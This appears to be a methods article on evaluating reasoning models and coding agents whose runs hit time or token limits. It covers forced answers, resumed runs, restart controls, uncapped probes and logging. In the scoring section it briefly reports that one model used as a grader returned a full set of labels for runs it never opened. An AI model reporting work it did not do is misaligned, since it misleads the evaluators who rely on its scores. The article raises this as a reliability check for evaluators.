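In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) had to decide how to score cut-off runs that seemed to be going well. They were studying compaction, in which a harness replaces an agent's history with something shorter when the context window fills up. In one real session, a coding agent chose a way to fix a copy-and-paste problem, but the harness compacted its history before it wrote the code, and the agent dropped the plan. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from the moment of compaction 105 times, 35 with each of three compaction methods, and counted how often the agent carried out its original plan. They had decided in advance to stop each run after 90 minutes and score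 only the code the agent had committed (saved to the project's history).

Nine runs reached the limit. Two had already committed the planned fix and counted as successes. Five had committed nothing, but their reasoning suggested that they were on track. Woolford and Suzuki then calculated the results in two other ways:

| Successes out of 35 | TC (their own method) | pi-vcc | Pi default |
|---|---|---|---|
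| Original rule | 24 | 12 | 13 |
| The two cut-off successes count as failures | 22 | 12 | 13 |
| All seven promising runs count as successes | 25 | 14 | 15 |

TC's lead was statistically significant every time, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the five runs were on track. Even if all four pi-vcc runs that hit the limit had succeeded, pi-vcc would have reached only 16.

Of the 105 other runs in the same experiment, 69 were "on track", in that the agent concluded that the planned fix was possible or started building it. The agent delivered the fix in 49 of those. Of the 20 in which it didn't, five ran out of time, and in the other 15 the agent had the right idea but did something else. In one of these, the agent called the fix "the real fix" and then built a different feature.

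Of the 64 runs that had the right idea and did not run out of time, 49 (77%) succeeded. At that rate, about four of the five runs that had the right idea but ran out of time would have delivered the fix. The true figure could be higher, since some of the five may have got further than having the idea. But the success rate varied with the compaction method, from 52% for pi-vcc to 86% for TC, so it may not carry over to other setups.

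### Confident conclusions and long reasoning

Readers can easily mistake a clear conclusion in the reasoning for a correct one. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a medical model on 434 patient descriptions, with a limit of 3,000 tokens for each first attempt. The two versions failed to give a usable answer in 94 and 93 cases, nearly always because they hit the limit. A program searched the unfinished reasoning for phrases such as "let's go with" and found a stated diagnosis in 75 cases for each version.

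The model mostly kept these diagnoses when the harness then forced it to answer, but only 41 and 42 of the 75 were correct (about 55%), compared with 84% and 82% for the attempts that finished. In one case, the model wrote "Let's go with Juvenile Idiopathic Arthritis" about a child with bone cancer. An evaluator who counted every run with a firm conclusion as a near success would have been wrong almost half the time.

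Length is another sign that an answer will be wrong. In Chen's experiment, Nemotron Nano's median correct answer took 1,833 tokens, and its median wrong answer took 9,924. A randomly chosen wrong answer was longer than a randomly chosen correct one 89% of the time.

Chen's figures also give an upper limit on how often very long runs succeeded. Only two of Nano's correct answers took more than 32,768 tokens, while nine of its responses reached the cap of 65,536. So at least 11 responses were still running at 32,768 tokens, and at most 2 in 11 of those, or 18%, were correct by 65,536. For Nemotron Super, the larger reasoning model, the same calculation gives at most 5 in 21, or 24%. These models usually solve the problems tested, so the limit may be different on tasks where even successful runs need long reasoning. Length may also reflect the difficulty of the problem more than the state of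 a particular run, which the next section discusses.

### Reasoning that the evaluator can't see

All of this requires access to the model's actual reasoning. Woolford and Suzuki chose an open-weight model partly because providers of hosted models such as Claude hide the reasoning or show only a summary. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-6.1 Terra, they could score the code but not trace how the agent had kept or lost its plan.

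A summary that gets the state of the run wrong can be worse than no summary. One of the three compaction methods had the model summarise its own session without access to its earlier reasoning. In 26 of 35 summaries, the model flatly said that the planned fix was impossible, although the agent had already worked out how to do it. An evaluator who had read only those summaries would have thought that most of the runs were at a dead end. Providers write their reasoning summaries differently, so their error rate may be different.

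When reasoning is hidden, the evaluator can still classify an agent's actions, files and test results. If the model was producing only hidden reasoning when the limit stopped it, the evaluator should record the end state as unknown. Even when the full reasoning is visible, it may not reflect how the model actually reaches its answer.

### Blind labels and truncated controls

People who know how a run ended, or what the right answer was, tend to let that knowledge affect how they read the text. A model may mention the correct idea once among twenty others, and a reader with the answer key will think the run had nearly succeeded. It helps if one labeller, without the key, records the end state and the last answer the model named, and someone else then compares that answer with the key.

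The labeller also shouldn't know which model or condition a run came from. Huang and colleagues withheld whether each answer was correct, but told the labeller the condition and whether the run had finished. To score the code in their study, Woolford and Suzuki removed words that could reveal the compaction method, shuffled the runs, and gave them to three separate copies of Claude Opus. In later experiments, they mixed in runs from the first experiment so that a scorer wouldn't get used to a batch that all looked alike.

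They also had four other models repeat the scoring. Three agreed with the original scores on at least 301 of 305 items, but GPT-6 Luna agreed on only 237. Its search skipped hidden folders and missed much of the code, but it still returned a full set of labels, scoring those runs without opening them.

Evaluators need controls to test whether a label predicts anything, because blinding doesn't show this. Controls are runs with a known outcome that the evaluator cuts at the same point as the others. Adewuyi and colleagues found that in 71 of the 75 unfinished cases from one version of their model, the stated diagnosis appeared at least twice in the last 500 tokens of reasoning. The same was true of 338 of the 340 attempts that finished, so this repetition doesn't show that the model was stuck. Explicitly choosing the diagnosis more than once was a better sign, occurring in 35 of the 75 unfinished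 cases and 15 of the 340 finished ones.

In the invented evaluation, the finished runs all ended before minute 30, so the evaluator has to make the cut earlier. In version B, the evaluator cuts the streams of the 58 runs that were still going at minute 20, shuffles them, and asks a labeller which ones look close to a solution. Suppose this is the result:

| Label at minute 20 | Correct by minute 30 | Wrong | Unfinished | Total |
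|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| Not close | 5 | 8 | 25 | 38 |

The label is informative, since 40% of the "close" runs succeeded in the next ten minutes, compared with 13% of the others. But most "close" runs did not succeed in that time.

The same labeller then reads the 30 cut-off runs as they stood at minute 30. If ten look close, we expect about 10 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.13 ≈ 7 successes by minute 40, and the model needs six to overtake its rival. If only three look close, we expect about five, which is not enough. In both estimates we assume that a run that looks close at minute 30 has the same chance of success as one that looked close at minute 20, but the runs that last longest may be the hardest. The 40% is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. With ten close runs, the expected number of successes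 could therefore be anywhere from about five to about nine, so the evaluator would have to continue some of the runs to find out whether the model overtakes its rival.

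## Forcing an answer or resuming from the point of the cut

An evaluator who has saved the text of a cut-off run can give it back to the model and either force an immediate answer or let the model continue reasoning from the cut, to see what it could have reached with more time. Resuming the run tests the critic's claim more directly, because that claim is about more time, but forcing an answer takes less compute and requires less access to the model.

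### What access each method needs

A language model picks each token based on the text so far. If the evaluator restores the same prompt and partial reasoning, with the same model and sampling settings, the resumed run is a fair sample of how the original run could have continued. Because sampling is random, each run is worth resuming several times.

Forcing an answer or resuming from the cut is easiest with an open-weight model on the evaluator's own hardware. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stored tokens rather than text, because converting tokens to text and back can change them slightly. A hosted service also works if it accepts prefilled reasoning, where the user supplies the start of the model's reasoning and the model continues it.

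Evaluators can't resume a run exactly on many closed services because these services hide the raw reasoning. Even if the evaluator has the full text, a service that accepts only finished messages would present the saved reasoning to the model as something the user wrote. Asking a model to "continue where you left off" in a new message is therefore not equivalent to resuming the original run. For an agent, the evaluator also has to restore the files and running programs as they were at the cut.

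To force an answer, the evaluator only needs to be able to read the model's reasoning and paste it into an ordinary request. If the reasoning is hidden, the evaluator can neither force an answer nor resume the run, and needs to run the model again without the cap, as the next section describes.

### Forced answers from seven models

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, forced answers from seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-OSS 120B. The 15,377 runs covered multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, two of them medical. They let the models finish, then cut the saved reasoning at various lengths and asked for an answer, so they knew how nearly every run had originally ended.

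They used two forcing methods. For five of the models, they sent a new request, with reasoning switched off, that contained the question and the partial reasoning and asked for an option letter and a confidence score. For GPT-OSS 120B and GLM-5.3 Flash, they put the partial reasoning where the model's own reasoning would go, closed that section, added the word "Answer:" and took the first option letter that the model produced. The second method requires a service that accepts raw text in the model's internal format.

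Runs that finished before the cut kept their own answers, so the average accuracy approaches that of the full runs as the cut moves later:

| Reasoning tokens before the cut | Accuracy with forced answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% |
| 500 | 65.5% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% |
| No cut | 76.9% |

The cut at 1,500 tokens interrupted about 42% of the runs, and 56.4% of the forced answers in those runs were correct. The interrupted runs accounted for all of the five-point loss in overall accuracy, which implies that they would have scored roughly 12 points higher if they had continued. A forced answer can therefore seriously understate what a run would have achieved. The loss was largest on GPQA-Diamond, where the cut lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 72.9%. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 94.1%.

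A correct forced answer is also weak evidence of progress, since the models answered more than half of the questions correctly with no reasoning. An evaluator should ask for an answer from the question alone too, to see how much the partial reasoning adds.

The answer should come from the model under test. Wang and colleagues also gave the last 1,000 tokens or so of reasoning to Jev, a model that scores the options without writing anything. Jev chose correctly in 65.0% of the interrupted runs, compared with 57.0% for the original models when they saw the same 1,000 tokens. But Jev also scored 68.0% across all questions without seeing any reasoning, so its correct answers may reflect its own ability more than the progress made in the interrupted run.

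The method used to force an answer may also matter. Among interrupted runs, the original models trailed Jev by 6.9 points with the ordinary request and by 12.8 points with the raw-text method. But the two methods were used with different models, which could explain the difference between the gaps.

### Three ways to read an answer from the same run

Carlon and colleagues call the procedure for getting an answer from a run a readout, and they define three:

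- The natural-terminal readout takes the answer from a run that finished without interruption.
- The prefix-probe readout closes the partial reasoning and takes the option letter to which the model gives the highest probability.
- The generated-answer continuation closes the partial reasoning and lets the model write a short answer.

In one experiment, Qwen3-14B answered 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option knowledge test, eight times each. It did so once with ordinary prompts and once with an instruction to reason concisely and reach a usable answer quickly. After 2,048 tokens, 28% of the ordinary runs and 18% of the concise runs were still unfinished. The apparent benefit of the instruction depends on how those runs are scored:

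| Scoring of unfinished runs | Ordinary | Concise | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 58.0% | 65.6% | +7.6 (5.8 to 9.5) |
| Most probable option | 72.1% | 73.1% | +1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4) |
| Generated answer | 70.9% | 73.1% | +2.2 (0.7 to 3.7) |

All three rows use the same saved reasoning. An evaluator who counts unfinished runs as failures would report a large improvement, one who uses the most probable option could not rule out zero improvement, and one who uses generated answers would report a small but clear improvement.

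The two forced-answer methods differ only on the ordinary runs, not the concise ones. Formatting may partly explain this, because a missing or malformed letter counts as wrong when the model writes its own answer. In a related test with the same model, questions and cut, 2.5% of ordinary runs gave no readable answer. At a cut of 512 tokens, the two methods gave similar gains of 3.8 and 4.1 points. An evaluator should choose the method before seeing any results, and use a second one as a check if the conclusion depends on a difference of one or two points.

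### How an interruption changes the run

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) cut off the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2 at points from 10% to 90% of its full length, on mathematics and programming tasks. Forced answers were generally more accurate when the cut came later, but the interruptions also changed the models' behaviour.

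After an early cut on a hard task, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could be ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, they reasoned in code comments. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. A forced answer can therefore include a lot of extra computation, in which case it no longer shows what the model could have said at the cut. Wang and colleagues limited this by allowing 48 tokens for the answer with one method and four with the other, which is practical when the answer is an option letter but not when it is a program.

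Wu and colleagues also asked the models to hurry, without cutting off their reasoning. On hard tasks, GPT-OSS and Qwen sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call panic. Accuracy fell by up to 30%. The prompt for a resumed run should therefore not mention a deadline or the earlier cut. The paper also reports a drop of up to 60% when the researchers changed the task partway through, but that isn't evidence about time limits.

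In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with continued reasoning. They took partial reasoning that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave it to another, usually stronger model. On GPQA Diamond, when given the first 20% of the reasoning, the second model was correct 21–34% of the time if forced to answer and 43–68% if allowed to continue. With the first 80%, the ranges were 16–25% and 26–50%. Continuing helped at both points, but a long stretch of bad reasoning was harder to recover from. Because a different model did the continuing, these figures don't show what the original model would have achieved.

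Carlon and colleagues ran a similar test on one model, Qwen3-14B. They took runs that had ended in a wrong answer, went back to an earlier point, and either forced an answer or resumed the run with a long extension. Across two benchmarks and three cut points, 20–30% of the forced answers were correct, compared with 26–38% of the resumed runs. Telling the model how much budget remained did not consistently help.

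All of these runs had failed, but about a third succeeded when the model tried again from partway through. A single continuation, whether it succeeds or fails, is therefore weak evidence of how a cut-off run would have ended.

### Comparing a resumed run with a fresh start

Even if most of the resumed runs succeed, the critic may be wrong to conclude that the model had nearly solved the tasks when the limit stopped it. Perhaps any run with that much total computation would have succeeded, in which case the partial work was not unusually promising.

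Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates these explanations with a restart control. The evaluator cuts a run after t tokens and resumes it several times, with up to B more tokens each time. The evaluator also starts fresh runs of the same task with a budget of t + B tokens, so that both kinds of run have the same total. The partial work gets credit only for the difference:

credit = (success rate of resumed runs) − (success rate of fresh runs with t + B tokens).

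For example, if runs are cut off at 3,072 tokens and resumed with 1,024 more, they are compared with fresh runs of 4,096 tokens. If 75% of the resumed runs and 50% of the fresh runs succeed, the difference of 25 percentage points is attributed to the partial work.

Bulut tested two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 mathematics problems, for 178 combinations of model and problem. For each combination, the model produced a run of up to 16,384 tokens, which Bulut cut at a series of points, or anchors, between 16 and 8,192 tokens. The model made four attempts to continue from each anchor, with 1,024 tokens for reasoning and 512 more for the answer. It also made four fresh attempts at each of four budgets: 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Bulut estimated the success rate at budgets in between.

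With a continuation budget of 1,024 tokens, some of Ministral's runs failed when continued from early anchors and succeeded from later ones. The later continuations succeeded because the remaining work fitted into the budget, not because the model had made a breakthrough, as it first seemed. When Bulut raised the budget to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from only the first 16 tokens of reasoning.

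Bulut then looked for partial work that a fresh run could not easily replace. At least 75% of continuations had to succeed, the credit had to be at least 50 points, and fresh runs of 4,096 tokens had to succeed less than 75% of the time. Only one of the 178 combinations met all three criteria.

Partial work that fails this demanding standard can still be useful. In nine cases, Bulut could compare runs resumed from a long stretch of Ministral's reasoning with fresh runs given exactly the same total budget. The resumed runs did better in all nine, with a median credit of 31 points. These cases probably overstate the benefit of partial work, because Bulut selected them from runs whose continuations had repeatedly succeeded from the last anchor. The nine belonged to a group of 13, and in 11 of those, fresh runs with the largest budget tested also reached 75%, so the partial work mostly saved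 tokens on problems that the model could have solved from scratch with a larger budget.

The fresh runs are informative even without the resumed ones. This is the share of problems that each model solved from scratch in the later, larger part of the study, leaving out those it could solve almost immediately:

| Budget for a fresh run | Ministral-3 3B | Gemma-4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 0% | 10–12% |
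| 2,048 tokens | 19% | 10–12% |
| 4,096 tokens | 45% | 10–12% |
| 8,192 tokens | 79% | 10–12% |

On the same benchmark, a cap of 2,048 tokens would have prevented most of Ministral's potential successes but almost none of Gemma's. The criticism that the cap hides successes would therefore apply to Ministral much more than to Gemma.

Four attempts per anchor is a small sample. If the true chance of success is 50%, at least three of four attempts succeed 31% of the time. Bulut therefore ran four more attempts wherever one to three of the first four had succeeded. Of these 148 ambiguous results, 55 still had three to five successes out of eight, so the outcome of many partial runs seems close to a coin toss. Larger models may behave differently, and Bulut proposes testing them next.

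### Predictors that only recognise easy problems

Predictions about cut-off runs need to be based on comparisons between runs of the same task, as in the restart control. In Chen's data, wrong answers were usually longer than correct ones, but hard problems tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors. Length could therefore predict failure very well across problems without predicting which of two runs at the same problem will fail.

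Bulut found a clear case of this with a predictor that uses a model's internal state after only four tokens of reasoning. The data were 256 runs by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on each of 128 mathematics problems. The predictor's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, was 0.849 when runs from different problems were pooled. It fell to 0.496, about chance, when Bulut compared runs only with others on the same problem, using the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The predictor was separating easy problems from hard ones and could not identify which runs on a given problem would succeed.

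A score based only on the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem did even better on the mixed data, reaching 0.981. It used no information from the run itself.

Partial reasoning may still help predict whether a run will succeed. A predictor that Bulut trained to ignore differences between problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, slightly above chance. These tests also stopped at 512 tokens, while an evaluator who reads the end of a cut-off run may have tens of thousands. But a label such as "close to a solution" needs the same check, which is whether, among several runs of the same task, those labelled "close" succeed more often than the others.

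### A worked example

Suppose the model in the invented evaluation generates 40 tokens a second, so its 30-minute limit allows 72,000 tokens. The evaluator resumes each of the 30 cut-off runs with another 24,000 tokens, or ten more minutes, and 18 succeed. The evaluator then starts one fresh run of each of those tasks with a limit of 96,000 tokens, and 18 of these also succeed.

The credit for the partial work is 18/30 − 18/30 = 0. The cut-off runs were in no better position than a typical run would be after 72,000 tokens on these tasks, so the critic can't claim that the limit interrupted unusually promising work.

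Under the time limit, the model solved none of these 30 tasks. With ten more minutes, it would have solved about 18, raising its total from 40 to about 58 out of 200. That is well above its rival's 45, but a fair comparison would give the rival's cut-off runs the same extension.

Some of the fresh runs may have succeeded because they were a second try, not because they had a larger budget. The evaluator can check this by re-scoring them at 72,000 tokens. If six had already succeeded by then, the other 12 needed the extra tokens.

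Other results would lead to different conclusions:

| Resumed runs that succeed | Fresh runs that succeed | Credit for partial work | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 0 points | The limit cost successes, but the partial work was nothing special |
| 18 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 40 points | The limit cost successes and interrupted unusually promising work |
| 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 points | Ten more minutes would have made little difference |

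With only 30 runs of each kind, the results could be equal even if the true success rates differed by 20 points in either direction. The fresh runs also use up to 2.88 million tokens, compared with 720,000 for the resumed ones. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the limit prevented successes can resume the cut-off runs and skip the restart control.

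## Running an uncapped probe and keeping its full output

An evaluator who can't resume the cut-off runs can instead run an uncapped probe, a small set of fresh runs on the same tasks without the time limit. This takes far less compute than repeating the whole evaluation. But the probe may not show whether the limit mattered if the evaluator changes too much, records too little or reruns failures without reporting it.

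### Writing the plan

The plan begins by stating the critic's claim specifically enough that a few runs could provide evidence against it. In the invented evaluation, the model would overtake its rival if six of its 30 cut-off runs, or one in five, had succeeded. The claim could therefore be that at least one in five of the runs still going at minute 30 will give a correct answer by minute 40.

The evaluator then lists every way a run can end:

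| How the fresh run ends | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| Correct between minutes 30 and 40 | Supports it |
| Correct after minute 40 | Counts against it, but supports the weaker claim that the model would have succeeded eventually |
| Past minute 30, with no correct answer at any point | Counts against it |
| Stopped between minutes 30 and 40 by another limit or a connection error | Unknown |
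| Any ending before minute 30 | Almost none, because the old limit would not have stopped this run |

The plan should also set the number of runs in advance, so that the evaluator can't stop as soon as the results look good. A later section covers how much one can conclude from a given number of runs.

Scoring rules need the same care. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared harnesses for coding agents, with a limit of 20 minutes per run. An early design document counted any run that hit the limit as a failure. In practice, the harness stopped the agent and the grader tested whatever code existed by then. Of 81 graded runs that hit the limit, 22 passed. Both rules are defensible, but they give different scores, and the first version of the paper said that these runs counted as failures. That version also called the study pre-registered, but according to the revision, no registration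 existed. A dated public copy of the plan lets readers check such claims.

The simplest way to choose tasks is to draw them at random from the cut-off runs. Arjmandi filled part of a task set by taking tasks in order of the hash of their names. An evaluator can sort the 30 cut-off tasks the same way and take the first ten. Because a hash scrambles each name in a fixed way, anyone can repeat the draw.

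It can make sense to pick the tasks where runs looked closest to a solution, because if even those runs don't succeed with more time, the critic's case that the model was about to succeed is weak. But the results then apply only to tasks chosen that way. Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which two systems had disagreed. These made up 9% of the original collection but 30% of the final set, and Arjmandi warns that the averages hold only for that selection.

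### Changing nothing except the limit

The probe should use the same model version, prompt, tools and settings as the original evaluation. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 100 research-level mathematics questions, shows how a second change can make a result hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions with web search but no code interpreter. It often used up its token budget on repeated searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions. With a code interpreter, it answered every question and solved 90. Stump and colleagues credit the interpreter, but the second run also used a higher effort setting, which makes a model reason for longer. The interpreter probably explains most of the gain, but these two runs can't show how much came from each change.

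Keeping the same model requires checking, because a name such as "gpt-5.5" can point to different dated versions over time. Arjmandi's harness requested the model's identifier before each phase of the study. At one point the check went to a reseller's default route, while the study used a specific supplier, so Arjmandi changed the check to test that supplier.

If the prompt states the time limit, for example "you have 30 minutes", leaving that line in the uncapped run may make the model hurry, and removing it changes the prompt as well as the limit. Either choice can be reasonable, but the plan should record it.

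Server conditions also vary. Arjmandi ran a small probe, on 12 tasks with two models, of a different limit, the maximum length of tool output that the harness passes to the model. The main runs allowed 100,000 bytes and the probe allowed 30,000. But the probe also ran on a different day, with eight runs at a time instead of 12, and with one run per task instead of two. Any of these differences could have affected the cost that Arjmandi was trying to compare.

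The effect of a time limit is easier to isolate than the effect of a limit on tool output. If the time limit only stops the run, each uncapped run serves as its own control, because the evaluator can re-score it as it stood at minute 30. Shortening tool output changes what the model reads and therefore what it does afterward, so testing that limit requires separate control runs.

Finally, the evaluator needs a rule for abandoning runaway runs. Stump and colleagues left Grok 4.7 out of their last round of tests because they had no way to limit its usage, and a single trial run had consumed more than 9 million input tokens. The rule might be to stop a run after four hours or $20 of spending, whichever comes first. This is also a cap, though a much looser one, so the evaluator should report the runs it ends as abandoned, not failed.

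### The limits that remain

Without the 30-minute limit, the model's maximum output length still limits how long a response can run. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens per response for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the same figure for that model. Reasoning counts towards this maximum. At 40 tokens a second, a response reaches it after 53 minutes, so the uncapped run lasts at most 23 minutes longer than the capped one.

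With a faster model, the extra time shrinks or disappears. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports an output speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5. At that speed, a response reaches 128,000 tokens in about 40 minutes. The model's fast mode is roughly 2.5 times as quick and takes about 16 minutes, so removing a 30-minute limit on a single response in that mode would have no effect.

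The maximum can also depend on how the evaluator sends the request. In June 2026, Anthropic allowed Claude Opus 4.8 and three older models up to 300,000 output tokens through its batch service, which accepts many requests at once and returns the results later. An evaluator who uses it gets a higher limit but no live record of the run.

For an agent, the output limit applies to each response separately, so the context window and the harness's own limits matter more. Most of Arjmandi's configurations had a 200-turn limit as well as the 20-minute limit, and one also had a budget of $8 per run. Lifting only the time limit would have left the other limits in place.

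A run can also hit limits on tool calls or account credit. Stump and colleagues had to run Gemini 3.8 Flash without code execution because its code interpreter regularly exceeded the provider's limit on tool calls. Even with a second attempt, the model gave no answer to 41 of the 100 questions. In Arjmandi's study, the OpenAI account ran out of credit during a screening round, and 72 runs in a row ended in errors.

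The plan should list these limits and estimate when each one would stop a run. If a probe reaches the output maximum at minute 53, it can test a claim about minute 40 but not one about two hours.

### Why a dropped connection can leave nothing to read

An ordinary request to a hosted model returns the whole response at the end, and nothing travels over the connection while the model works. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* warns that some networks drop idle connections, which can make the request fail before any response arrives. If that happens at minute 50, the model may have generated 120,000 tokens, and the evaluator receives none of them. The log records the failure but not whether the model was writing up a solution or repeating one sentence.

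Default library settings can cut off a long request well before 30 minutes. Anthropic's software library rejects an ordinary request that is estimated to take more than ten minutes, and OpenAI's guide to long-running requests also mentions a ten-minute default in its library. If an evaluator removes the 30-minute limit but leaves such a default in place, the probe will have a shorter time limit than the original evaluation.

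Streaming avoids most of this because the provider sends the output in small pieces as the model produces it, which keeps the connection busy and lets the harness save each piece on arrival. However, AWS's *Troubleshooting API error codes* lists streaming among the long requests that can have timeouts and resets. The harness also has to write the pieces to disk. Anthropic's library has a function that collects the stream and returns only the finished message, so a harness that relies on this function alone has no finished message to save if the connection breaks first.

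Some providers also offer a background mode, in which the run continues on the server even if the evaluator disconnects. OpenAI numbers each piece of the stream, so the harness can reconnect and continue from the last piece it received, but only if the original request asked for streaming. Google's *Background execution* describes a similar system for Gemini. For a probe, reconnecting to the same run is much better than starting a new one, as explained below.

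Background mode also changes what a time limit does. Closing the connection cancels an ordinary OpenAI response, but a background response continues until it finishes or the harness explicitly cancels it. If a harness only stopped waiting at minute 30, some of its "cut-off" runs may have finished on the server, and the evaluator should look for them before paying for new ones. In projects with strict data-retention settings, the evaluator has to look quickly, because OpenAI deletes background responses after roughly ten minutes unless storage is both available to the project and requested.

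### What to archive

| Item | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Raw stream, with the time each piece arrived | What the model was doing at any minute, and how fast it was generating |
| Token counts exactly as the provider reported them | How much output the run received, whatever the server load |
| Stop reason, from both the provider and the harness | Which limit ended the run, if any did |
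| Errors and retries, with the provider's request IDs | Whether earlier attempts died before the recorded one |
| Settings, including effort, speed mode and every limit | Whether anything changed apart from the tested limit |
| Model identifier from each response | Whether the same model produced both sets of runs |
| Complete tool results, with their original length | What the model saw, and whether the harness had shortened it |
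| Final state, including files and the last answer | Whether the model had already solved the task when the run ended |

According to Anthropic's *Streaming messages*, a Claude stream opens with the model's name, continues with the reasoning and the answer, and gives the stop reason and the final token count only at the end. A harness that closes the connection at minute 30 receives neither, so it has to record that it stopped the run and estimate the token count from the text it has.

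The missing counts can represent a substantial cost. In Arjmandi's study, 58 runs on the Anthropic account ended without a usage record, and the remaining records accounted for only $701 of a $989 bill. One of the two harnesses cost between 0.7 and 2.3 times as much per solved task as the other, depending on which incurred the missing $288, so Arjmandi could not determine which was cheaper.

Evaluators should keep the provider's original figures as well as any totals they calculate. Anthropic reports token counts cumulatively within a stream, so adding them up overstates the total. Arjmandi made a related mistake with cached input, which is text the provider has recently processed and charges less for. One harness already included cached input in its input count, and Arjmandi's software added it again, so 1,000 tokens could appear as 1,950. The first version of the paper based its conclusions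 about cost on these inflated figures. Arjmandi could recalculate the figures because the original records had survived.

The text of a stream can also mislead readers if it is saved without the run's settings and the other stream events. Claude models can stream a condensed summary of their reasoning, or none of it, depending on a setting, so an archive without that setting doesn't show whether a short passage is all the model wrote. A stream may also pause while the model prepares input for a tool, so a gap in the timestamps doesn't prove that the run was stuck. Sometimes another model takes over partway through a response, and a marker in the stream shows where. A harness that saves only the text loses this marker, and readers will attribute the whole response to one model.

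A harness can miss errors in the same way. A streamed request returns a success code when it starts, but an error can still arrive later. If the harness logs only that code, a run that failed because the server was overloaded looks successful.

### Checking that the limit applied at all

Arjmandi's probe of tool output failed because the archive kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result. The 30,000-byte maximum had an effect only if some tool produced more than 30,000 bytes, and the archive can't show whether any did. Arjmandi inspected almost 8,000 saved results, and none was longer than 2,000 characters. A 5,000-byte result, which neither maximum would shorten, looks the same in this archive as a 90,000-byte result, which the probe would have cut by two-thirds.

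The first version of the paper reported that the probe had ruled out tool output as an explanation for the difference in cost. The revised version rightly calls the probe inconclusive, because if the lower maximum never applied, the probe compared two identical treatments. Arjmandi recommends logging the original length of every tool result and whether the harness shortened it. The equivalent for a time limit is to log each run that the timer stopped and the elapsed time when it stopped.

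*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that has an agent attempt a task repeatedly until a separate check accepts the result. All 69 of the ready-made tasks supplied with it declared a time limit, but the software checked that limit only before each attempt, so the declared limit could not stop an attempt already under way. One run with a limit of 120 seconds spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt. It ended only because another part of the software had a default limit of 300 seconds, which the task had not specified.

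An evaluator who probed that system by removing the 120-second limit would have seen the same attempt end at the same moment, and might have concluded that extra time made no difference, even though the run had received none.

Once Bhardwaj and colleagues enforced the limits, they found that most were far too short. In 65 of the 69 tasks, up to ten attempts had to share 60 seconds. Across 31 turns by real agents, the median turn took 48.3 seconds, so a typical run would have ended during its second attempt. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration program used for testing took less than half a second per attempt.

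Bhardwaj and colleagues propose asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces a limit. Before a probe, an evaluator can set the limit to two seconds and confirm that the harness stops a run in the middle of a response. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed their enforcement code and tried this, the run lasted 60.1 seconds. The evaluator can also check for other limits by setting the tested limit to several hours. If a trial run still stops at minute 10, something else is stopping it.

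### Reruns that favour short runs

Many harnesses rerun a task after a timeout or an error. Anthropic's library automatically retries after connection and server errors, up to twice by default. In the first round of the Leipzig tests, Stump and colleagues reran a model up to three times if it timed out or produced an error, and recorded an incorrect answer if it kept failing. Rerunning is a sensible way to handle unreliable servers, but when a time limit caused the failure, it changes what the score measures by giving the model extra attempts to finish in time.

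Suppose that a single run of a task has a probability c of finishing correctly within the limit, w of finishing with a wrong answer, and u of being unfinished, with c + w + u = 1. If the harness reruns the task until a run finishes, up to k attempts in all, the probability that it records a correct answer is

c × (1 + u + u² + … + uᵏ⁻¹).

With c = 0.2, w = 0.1 and u = 0.7, the probability is 20% with one attempt and 44% with three. As k grows, it approaches c / (c + w), or 67%, which is the accuracy among finished runs. The harness records answers only from runs that finish within the limit, so the reruns provide no evidence about what the long runs would have produced.

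Models are also harder to compare when only some of them are rerun. In a later round, Stump and colleagues reran GPT-5.5 Pro whenever it failed to answer, but did not do the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, which left 50 of its 300 runs without an answer. GPT-5.5 Pro was correct in 79% of runs and Gemini in 47%, and Stump and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly. The missing answers explain at most part of the gap, because Gemini would have reached only 64% even if reruns had turned all 50 into correct answers.

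The Leipzig tests also show how a time limit can affect scores without stopping many runs. Stump and colleagues lowered the effort setting for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro because these models timed out too often at the highest level. At lower effort, fewer runs hit the limit, but accuracy may also fall. To measure any loss, an evaluator would have to restore the highest effort as well as lift the time limit. The loss may be small, since the same project later found that newer Claude models gave the same answers at maximum effort while using twice the tokens.

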